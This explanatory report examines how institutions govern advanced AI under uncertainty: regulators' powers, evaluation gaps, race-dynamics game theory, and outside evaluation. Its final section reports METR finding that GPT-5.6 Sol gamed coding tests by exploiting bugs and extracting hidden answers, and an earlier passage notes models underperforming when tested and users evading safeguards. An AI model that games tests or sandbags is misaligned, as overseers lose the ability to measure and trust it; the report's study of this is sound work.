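# Institutional capacity and coordination for governing advanced AI under uncertainty

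## What governing advanced AI requires of institutions

Advanced AI, which many writers call frontier AI, is general-purpose artificial intelligence at or near the limit of what such systems can currently do. Unlike software built for one job, a general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract, look for flaws in a web server and answer chemistry questions. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the leading models, and people nearly everywhere use them. Governing advanced AI means setting up and applying the norms, laws, procedures and institutions that shape how those companies develop, release and use their models. This includes voluntary promises and technical standards as well as statutes.

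*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, describes governance research as an emerging field that borrows from arms control, economics, law and the history of technology, though it lists histories of concern about AI risk that go back to the 1950s. It sorts the research into studies of the problem, studies of who can influence AI and how, and concrete proposals. The literature on the problem is better organised than the literature on proposals. The review classes AI governance as, among other things, a collective action problem, and the barriers it lists include the difficulty of building enough state capacity to carry out AI laws. Governments took up the subject together in 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

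### Power, ability and agreement

Institutional capacity is an institution's practical ability to do its task, which depends on its staff, expertise, information, money, legal powers and procedures. Coordination means that actors adjust their actions to one another's, either by agreement or because of what they expect others to do, to reach a result none can reach alone. People who discuss AI policy often conflate the legal power to act, the ability to use that power, and agreement with others, though in practice an institution can have some of these without the rest.

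Regulators can have the power to demand information without the ability to evaluate it, as happened in bank supervision. Basel II, a set of international rules on bank capital, required large banks to disclose their internal risk models and show that they complied. The banks' paperwork was in order throughout. But according to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), regulators lacked the technical capacity to judge whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible only in the 2008 financial crisis.

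In AI the opposite gap is at least as common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. It found that almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its own findings, and that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. A government can therefore employ people who recognise a dangerous model and still have no lawful way to respond.

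Even a government with both power and ability can govern AI only within its jurisdiction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, that companies can move to escape strict rules and that harm can occur far from where the system was built. Agreements with other governments address these problems, but they limit national freedom to experiment and can take years to negotiate.

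All this applies to a rule's scope as much as to its enforcement. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company can count these operations, but the count misses the gains developers now also get by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed number. This definition tracks the danger more closely, but somebody must be able to measure capability before anyone knows whom a rule based on it covers.

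### Who can compel whom

Developers, the companies that train advanced models, have no public authority, but they decide which models to train, who gets access to them and when to release them. They also control internal deployment, meaning use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Independent evaluators, non-government organisations that test models or audit safety practices, cannot compel developers to do anything. The largest companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

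Governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand a model or block a release. Its US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's CAISSI page, the centre works through voluntary agreements with developers and helps with voluntary standards.

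The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its current name after President Trump ordered agencies in late September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that, for now, the new phrase covers the same technologies as the old one. The centre does the testing, while other offices in its parent, the Commerce Department, have the legal power to impose restrictions. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* recounts that the department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting the developer Anthropic in June 2026.

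Binding rules come from fewer places. The EU AI Office, which shares enforcement of the EU's AI Act with the wider European Commission and national authorities, can require developers to document general-purpose models and meet further duties if a model poses systemic risk, backed by fines. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so US states supply many of the binding rules, and California can hold developers above its compute threshold to duties on catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. China's regulators, prominently the Cyberspace Administration of China, issue binding rules for providers of generative AI, including rules on labelling synthetic content and on services that imitate human companionship. At the United Nations, the Independent International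 Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report in July 2026, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance can inform governments and bring them together, but neither can compel a government or company to act.

### Four uncertainties

Those who hold these powers have to use them while unsure of four things, each of which calls for a different remedy.

One uncertainty is what current models can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in real use. Some tests overstate a model's ability because it can find the right answer by a shortcut. Others miss abilities because models can increasingly tell a test from real use and can underperform when tested. More and better testing reduces this uncertainty.

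Testing helps much less with the pace of progress. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on evidence published before December 2025, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The level has risen since then, but the rate matters more for institutions. Task length grew at least threefold in a year, and few legislatures could draft and pass a major law in that time. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

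Institutions also need to know whether safeguards work. Users can still sometimes extract harmful material by rephrasing a request, splitting it into small steps, or writing in a language that was rare in the training data. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability standard, but computer scientists cannot yet give an equivalent assurance that an AI system will avoid a specified harmful behaviour. A safeguard that survives repeated attacks deserves some trust, but testing may have to start again with a more capable model.

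Finally, nobody is sure what rivals have. Developers keep much of their training data, internal test results and strongest models to themselves. The gap between countries is also uncertain. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments that put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones as of mid-2026. An American official who believes the gap is three months will see less than half as much time for caution, without losing the lead, as one who believes it is eight. Because somebody knows the missing facts, the natural remedies are disclosure and verification, meaning checks by an outside party that a rule or agreement is being kept.

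### Risk and deep uncertainty

People ordinarily call all four "risks", but decision theorists reserve the word for cases in which one can list the possible outcomes and put defensible probabilities on them. A motor insurer faces risk in this sense. It cannot predict which driver will crash, but it has records of millions who did and did not. Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes.

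Suppose, for example, that a precaution costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 1,000. On average, it is worth taking if the chance of the loss exceeds 1%. An official who puts the chance at 0.1% expects to lose 1 unit without the precaution and declines it. Another official, who puts the chance at 5%, expects to lose 50 and takes it. Both calculate correctly but start from different estimates of the chance. They could work out whose estimate is closer if they had enough records of comparable past cases, but without any such cases they have no way to settle the disagreement.

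Forecasts of AI progress involve uncertainty more than measurable risk. The OECD's scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau to acceleration. Xavier (2026) explains in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the OECD treats them as plausible futures without assignable probabilities and finds the evidence too thin to rule any of them out. Law drafted for measurable risk fits this uncertainty badly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) criticises the EU AI Act for defining systemic risk through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", because harms in a complex system can cascade in ways that nobody foresaw. Courts seem to need some such limit on liability, since a company can hardly be liable for what no one could have anticipated, but the limit leaves no one responsible for unforeseen harms.

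### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting until the uncertainty clears makes a technology harder to steer, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can steer it easily but do not know what it will do. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his formula: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what a technology will do, firms have invested in it, users depend on it and other systems rely on it.

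Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma" resembles Collingridge's, but adds that acting early on thin evidence may entrench an ineffective rule. Waiting for conclusive evidence, meanwhile, may leave society exposed. Two features of AI make late correction harder. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, nobody can recall them. And because a few models underlie products in medicine, finance and education, correcting a model after deployment disrupts all the products built on it. Collingridge's picture of a maturing technology also leaves out the pace of new releases. By the time researchers understand one generation of models, developers may have released the next, so waiting can yield good evidence about an outdated system.

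Earlier action is not always better. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, warns that early attempts to regulate cyber activities sometimes over-reached. *Advanced AI Governance* adds the examples of weather modification and deep-seabed mining, where legal work began long before the technology arrived. However, it also cites a study of nearly 100 environmental cases, which found that fear of false alarms had often stalled action, although false alarms were rare. Environmental hazards are an imperfect guide to AI, but this record counts against treating delay as the neutral choice.

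Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome by keeping a technology flexible enough to correct after mistakes come to light, an approach that *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes as widely advocated. The closest instrument in AI is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated threshold is crossed. The threshold is usually a level of measured capability. This lets the parties debate the response in advance and the evidence when it arrives. How well the commitment works depends on the people who measure the threshold and those who must act on the result.

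### Capacity as a chain

Suppose a new model can break into hospital networks without human help. Someone has to discover this, either in a test or through an incident, which is an event where an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm or acts outside its authorised scope. Someone has to determine whether it was a fluke or a skill any user could call on, someone with authority has to decide what to do, and someone has to carry out the decision. Other developers and governments then have to match the response, because restricting one model achieves little if a competitor offers an equal one next month. If they have an agreement, they also have to keep to it. The response window is the time between one party's breach and the point where action by another party no longer helps.

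If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five work is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If an arrangement has five independent steps that must all succeed, and each works 80% of the time, the whole arrangement fails about two times in three. To reach 80% overall, each step would have to work about 96% of the time. The arithmetic also suggests focusing effort on any step that is much weaker than the rest. When all five steps work 80% of the time, perfecting one raises the total from 33% to 41%. But if one step works only 20% of the time and the other four stay at 80%, the total is 8%, and doubling the weak step's success rate doubles the total to 16%.

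Nobody has measured such success rates for AI. The closest evidence is a survey in which the World Internet Conference looked for published arrangements in 24 countries up to August 2026. Matching five of its indicators to the steps gives a rough picture.

| Step | Nearest indicator in the survey | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | Identifying and monitoring risk signals | 16 of 24 |
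| Understood | Safety research and risk modelling | 11 of 24 |
| Decided on | Organisation, resources, willingness to govern and ability to implement | 7 of 24 |
| Acted on | Incident response, recovery and review | around 40% |
| Matched by others | Cross-border warnings, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |

These are counts of countries, so multiplying them would be meaningless. A published arrangement may also not work when it is needed. Technology companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent also contributed to the report. Still, the pattern fits Schwab and colleagues' finding, from legal texts in a different sample, that governments have built more capacity to monitor models than to place duties on the companies that make them.

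The figure of 33% assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which is not true of real institutions. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of seeing a danger by the chance of understanding it once seen, and so on down the chain. If each step taken alone still works 80% of the time, the combined figure can be anything from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if all the failures fall on the same cases. For instance, a developer that conceals its test results can make detection, analysis and matching all fail together. The combined figure drops to 0 if each step fails on a different fifth of the cases, because every case then fails at some step.

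Failures to detect a danger, decide on a response and act in time could plausibly affect the same dangers or different ones. Shared causes, such as secrecy or a hostile government, make the failures occur together. Collingridge's dilemma spreads them across different dangers, because one spotted early comes with weak evidence, which stalls the decision, while one with overwhelming evidence may leave too little time to act. Some dangers can be caught later, when a skill that testers missed shows up in a minor incident. But better detection alone will probably help less than multiplying the success rates of the three stages suggests, since many of the extra warnings will be early and ambiguous, and officials find those hardest to decide on.

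## Why developers and governments race when both would prefer caution

A government may understand a danger and have the power to act, yet do nothing because it expects foreign companies to carry on regardless. A developer's managers can reason the same way about a competitor. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this reasoning is sound. Much of the dispute about whether an AI race is inevitable is over which of two simple games the race resembles.

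### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose sides A and B each choose between racing and restraint, which means developing more slowly with full precautions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if both choose restraint than if both race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
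|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers or governments, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races, B reasons likewise, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 5. Trust doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. Only a penalty or reward large enough to make holding back the better choice would change the outcome.

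The stag hunt, or assurance game, is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when just one payoff changes, the one for racing alone, which is now 3.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The best reply to restraint is now restraint, and the best reply to racing is still racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. A's best choice depends on p, the probability that B restrains. Restraint gives A an average of 5p, and racing gives 3p + (1 − p). Restraint is better when

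5p > 1 + 2p, or p > 1/3.

If the payoff from racing alone is T instead of 3, the required probability that B holds back becomes 1/(6 − T). It rises to 1/2 when T is 4 and to 2/3 when T is 4.5. At T = 5, restraint only ties with racing, even if A is certain B will hold back. Above 5, racing is better at every probability, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Two sides can race even when both have stag-hunt payoffs. Suppose each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs and will race no matter what. Then neither can put the chance of the other's restraint above 30%, which is below the 1/3 needed to make restraint worthwhile, so both race. Each then takes the other's racing as proof that the other has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs.

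### Which game fits AI

People who see AI as a prisoner's dilemma assume that racing alone would bring a large prize. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the assumptions of people who favour racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. These people believe that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They conclude that national security depends on who gets there first, and they believe some rival is already racing or soon will be. To prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, they must also believe that the winner is likely to keep control of what it builds.

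The stag hunt fits better if racing endangers the racer too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the race imply this danger. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its owner military dominance, rivals have reason to attack before anyone finishes building it. The same power would make losing control of it catastrophic, and could undermine democracy in the country that won. They therefore call the race a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

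The argument that the race is a stag hunt is stronger for states than for companies. A developer that falls behind may lose its investors and staff, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company. Its managers could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if their governments face a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and try to turn it into a different game by correcting the payoffs. A side initially gets 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from racing alone, 0 from being left behind and 2 from mutual racing. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of risks such as war and loss of control, but racing is still the better choice whatever the other side does. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, arguing that a small lead may not bring dominance and that rivals can steal model weights or sabotage data centres.

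They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint now both pay 3. If the rival races, racing pays 1 and restraint pays 0, so any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. Their case therefore depends on a separate claim, that a rival is less likely to race against a side that holds back, and that cooperation or deterrence can reduce the likelihood further. This seems plausible for a rival that fears falling behind, but much less so for one that wants to dominate.

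Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two sides can sustain restraint if they play repeatedly. In the first table, a side that breaks mutual restraint gains 1 once, but loses 4 in every later round if the other side responds by racing forever. Restraint is the better choice as long as each side values each round at least a fifth as much as the one before. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper written with AI assistance, objects that such results need patient players, endless rounds and observable actions, and argues that AI development lacks these conditions. If one side gained a decisive advantage, the rounds would end because the other could no longer retaliate.

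Dasdan's evidence is weaker. He cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons governance. But a drone does not threaten the side that builds it the way an uncontrollable AI system would, so the drone war can't show whether a shared danger would restrain competitors.

### How competition wears down safety

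Real developers usually choose how much safety to give up, rather than making a single choice between racing and restraint. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each of n teams has a capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

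A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that shaves a small amount ε off its safety raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and now it carries an extra disaster risk of ε when it does, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

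s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, the safety level s is 1/2, so half of all races end in disaster. Adding two more teams lowers s to 1/4. If the original two teams halve their enmity instead, s rises to 1 and no races end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

Their result on information is less intuitive. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give when µ = 2.

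| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when all the teams are weak. When every team's capability is known to all, the strongest team wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. Its safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams, so at full enmity a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

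As skill matters more relative to corner-cutting (a higher µ), it becomes rare for every team to be weak, while close races remain fairly common. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 10, the chance of disaster is about 1% when each team knows only its own capability and about 10% when both know everything. Shared knowledge can instead reduce the risk if enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, it lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

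Developers in the model are safest when they don't know their own capability, but this condition is of little use as a policy. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew which route would lead to powerful AI. Developers now test their own models constantly, and any regime that measures dangerous capabilities needs them to do so. The remaining choice is between the conditions in the last two columns.

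### When disclosure helps and when it harms

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state whose performance exceeds its rival's by d wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the stronger state wins 55% of the time when m = 1, 73% when m = 5 and 88% when m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut in safety buys a larger increase in the chance of winning.

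Disclosure has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, since the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has no need to hurry, but states that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, disclosure makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. At low decisiveness, even close rivals gain too little from recklessness to risk it, while secrecy leads weak states to gamble. At high decisiveness, the added danger when rivals are close outweighs the benefit of reduced competition when the gap is wide.

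Their historical examples fit the pattern. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles without proving what it had. American officers believed they were far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By contrast, the public launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed that the two countries were close and set off the space race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race with its rivals.

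These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races for new technology from the stockpiling of existing arms, but measure the missile race partly by stockpile size. South Africa also differed from the superpowers in many ways besides secrecy.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and high near the end of a race or in established fields. If so, disclosing competitors' capabilities would help early and could become harmful later, though decision-makers might not know which stage they were in. Competitors who believe the race is decisive behave as they would if it were, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can raise the risk.

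They also consider races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, as an advanced AI model from a second-placed developer might. Both sides then take fewer precautions. Each bears the full burden of its own safety measures but shares the benefit with its rival, and the likely loser, which tends to be less careful, adds to the danger.

### Unknown thresholds

The parties may also be unsure where the danger begins or how bad it would be, and these two uncertainties have very different effects. Suppose ten countries can each pay for precautions, and each loses 20 unless their total spending reaches 100. If nine have paid 10 each, the tenth will pay 10 to avoid losing 20. Now suppose they know only that the loss is between 10 and 30, with an average of 20. A country that decides based on the average loss will still pay.

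Uncertainty about the threshold can remove each country's incentive to pay. Suppose the required total is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. Once spending has passed 50, each further unit costs its payer 1 and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which saves that country 0.2 on average. The ten countries together save 2, so they should spend more, but none of them has reason to pay, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the range narrows to between 95 and 105, each unit within it lowers the chance by ten percentage points and saves its payer 2, so paying makes sense again.

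Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found this pattern in laboratory games about climate change. In their 2012 experiment, groups could generally avert disaster when they knew where the threshold was, even if they did not know how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold's location was uncertain. In their 2014 follow-up, groups often succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites climate experiments for the claim that cooperation collapses when a threshold's "location or consequences" are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg's results support this only for location.

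People playing for small sums in a laboratory are a poor stand-in for cabinets or company boards, but the reasoning behind the result doesn't depend on who plays. In AI, where the threshold lies is less clear than how bad crossing it would be. Many people who agree that losing control of an AI system would be terrible disagree about how capable a system would have to be before it could happen. If the games are a guide, research that narrows the range of plausible thresholds would encourage cooperation more than further evidence of how bad the outcome would be.

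### Could self-interest support a moratorium?

Many critics of a moratorium on superintelligence assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", a claim quoted and disputed in the 2026 forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replies to such critics with a model in which two states each choose to pause or race. A racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe.

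Take two equally capable states, with winner-takes-all stakes (W = 1) and fairly little luck in the race. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to 82%. This is worth doing if C is 1, but not if C is 2. Working through their formulas gives three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
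- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

A smaller prize lowers both boundaries, and so does more luck.

An unequal race can be harder to stop. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both paused. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races anyway because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier analysis of risky technology races, finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader can also secure restraint by sharing other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous one, and this bargain is self-enforcing under some conditions.

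The most serious objection is that states care too much about relative power for any of this to work. The formulas give fairly exact limits on how much they can care. Let W be a state's loss if its rival wins safely and 1 + C its loss in a catastrophe, both measured against a safe win of its own. In the equal race above, a mutual pause is stable only if the loss from catastrophe is at least 2.6 times the loss from a rival's safe win. For a state to pause while its rival races, it must be at least about 9.9 times.

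A government that sees rule by its rival as no better than a catastrophe has a ratio of 1, and it will race. This case does not arise in Roussel and colleagues' analysis because they cap W at 1 while letting C grow without limit. But a desire for power doesn't by itself defeat a moratorium, since a state that loses control of its AI or no longer exists has no relative power. The objection works against people who fear a serious but recoverable accident, but it is much weaker against those who think human extinction is a real possibility.

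Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. The letters and polls show that researchers and the public are worried, but not that governments rank catastrophe far below defeat. The American institute they cite has since dropped "safety" from its name. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence.

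A deeper problem is that when both states "pause" in the model, one of them still goes on to win, with no risk of catastrophe. This describes a slower race with perfect precautions, not a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence. Such a ban would remove the benefits of winning along with the dangers, so the model supports careful development more clearly than it supports a ban.

### Companies that watch each other

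After the heads of several American developers spoke in favour of "pacing the frontier", Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied slower development in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two profit-seeking firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but firms that start level cannot sustain joint restraint. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. If the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

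Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as racing firms do. Slowing to the pace of safety research would then lower their profit growth by 10 percentage points. If being ahead of safety research by any amount carries the same constant risk, the firms would jointly prefer to slow to that pace once the risk exceeded about 10% a year. The public would want them to slow down at a much lower level of risk, because the firms count only their own lost profits and not the harm to others.

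Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead internally before its rival can respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure can be dangerous, but the states in their model choose their level of safety only once, after learning how close the contest is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep responding to each other, so they can use disclosure to check whether a rival is still holding back. An inspector who reported breaches of a pace limit without publishing a ranking of capabilities might therefore provide much of the benefit of disclosure with less of the danger.

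### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government is made up of many people playing strategic games of their own. An American president faces an election every four years, and may lose more politically from visibly falling behind China than from a small increase in the chance of a disaster after leaving office. A third or fourth serious competitor would probably make a moratorium even harder, and any agreement also depends on how quickly its members can detect a breach.

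In both race-to-the-finish models, safety only slows a team down. This isn't always true of products, since a bank or hospital may pay more for a system that behaves reliably. Where customers reward the same precautions that prevent disasters, competition can raise safety. This is less likely for dangers that customers don't bear, such as a stranger using a model to attack somebody else's network.

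Several of the models also stop when one side wins, though in practice the loser would keep developing its own systems and could cause a disaster later. Other work has begun to relax such assumptions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) lets shared risks accumulate and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel and colleagues report that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines both games in one model that includes what states earn along the way and what they believe about costs and timelines.

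Beliefs about the danger may matter most. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states face the same C, but real governments under deep uncertainty will not agree on it. Suppose A thinks a catastrophe would cost 2 and B thinks it would cost 1 in the model's equal race. A would pause if B did, but B would race even if A paused, so A races too. A promise from A to hold back would not change B's choice, but evidence that convinced B of the danger could.

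## What outsiders can observe about advanced AI

Evidence of danger can change what a government or developer decides, but most of that evidence comes from inside a few companies. Outsiders get it from tests, reports of computing power, incident reports, company disclosures, employees who speak up and publicly visible traces. Developers control much of what outsiders learn from these sources, and their legal duties mostly begin when a model reaches customers.

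### Capability tests

Independent evaluators usually test a model by agreement with its developer, and the developer decides how much they see. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on these terms in June. OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails) and the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report.

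METR's informal understanding was that OpenAI would check the evaluation only for confidential material, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The main result of such a test is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model runs for ten hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR set GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The evaluators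 then fit a curve to the results. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly half.

This works well when a model fails most of the longest tasks. But suppose it completes 60% of the tasks that take a person 24 hours, and the test has no longer tasks. The horizon then lies beyond the data, and its value depends heavily on b, the slope of the curve. It is 54 hours if b is 0.5 and about 180 hours if b is 0.2.

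GPT-5.6 Sol added a second difficulty by cheating, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts. In one task, the model put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, though it believes prompts and task wording also affect the rate.

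| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the test's reliable range |

A horizon of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With a horizon of 270 hours, it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and the top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. By contrast, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

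None of the three scoring methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's skill, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer as equal to doing the work, although a regulator worried about hacking might consider the exploits themselves a relevant skill.

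METR considered none of the figures robust, but still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. Without a robust measurement of its own, METR had to rely on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared from its own results.

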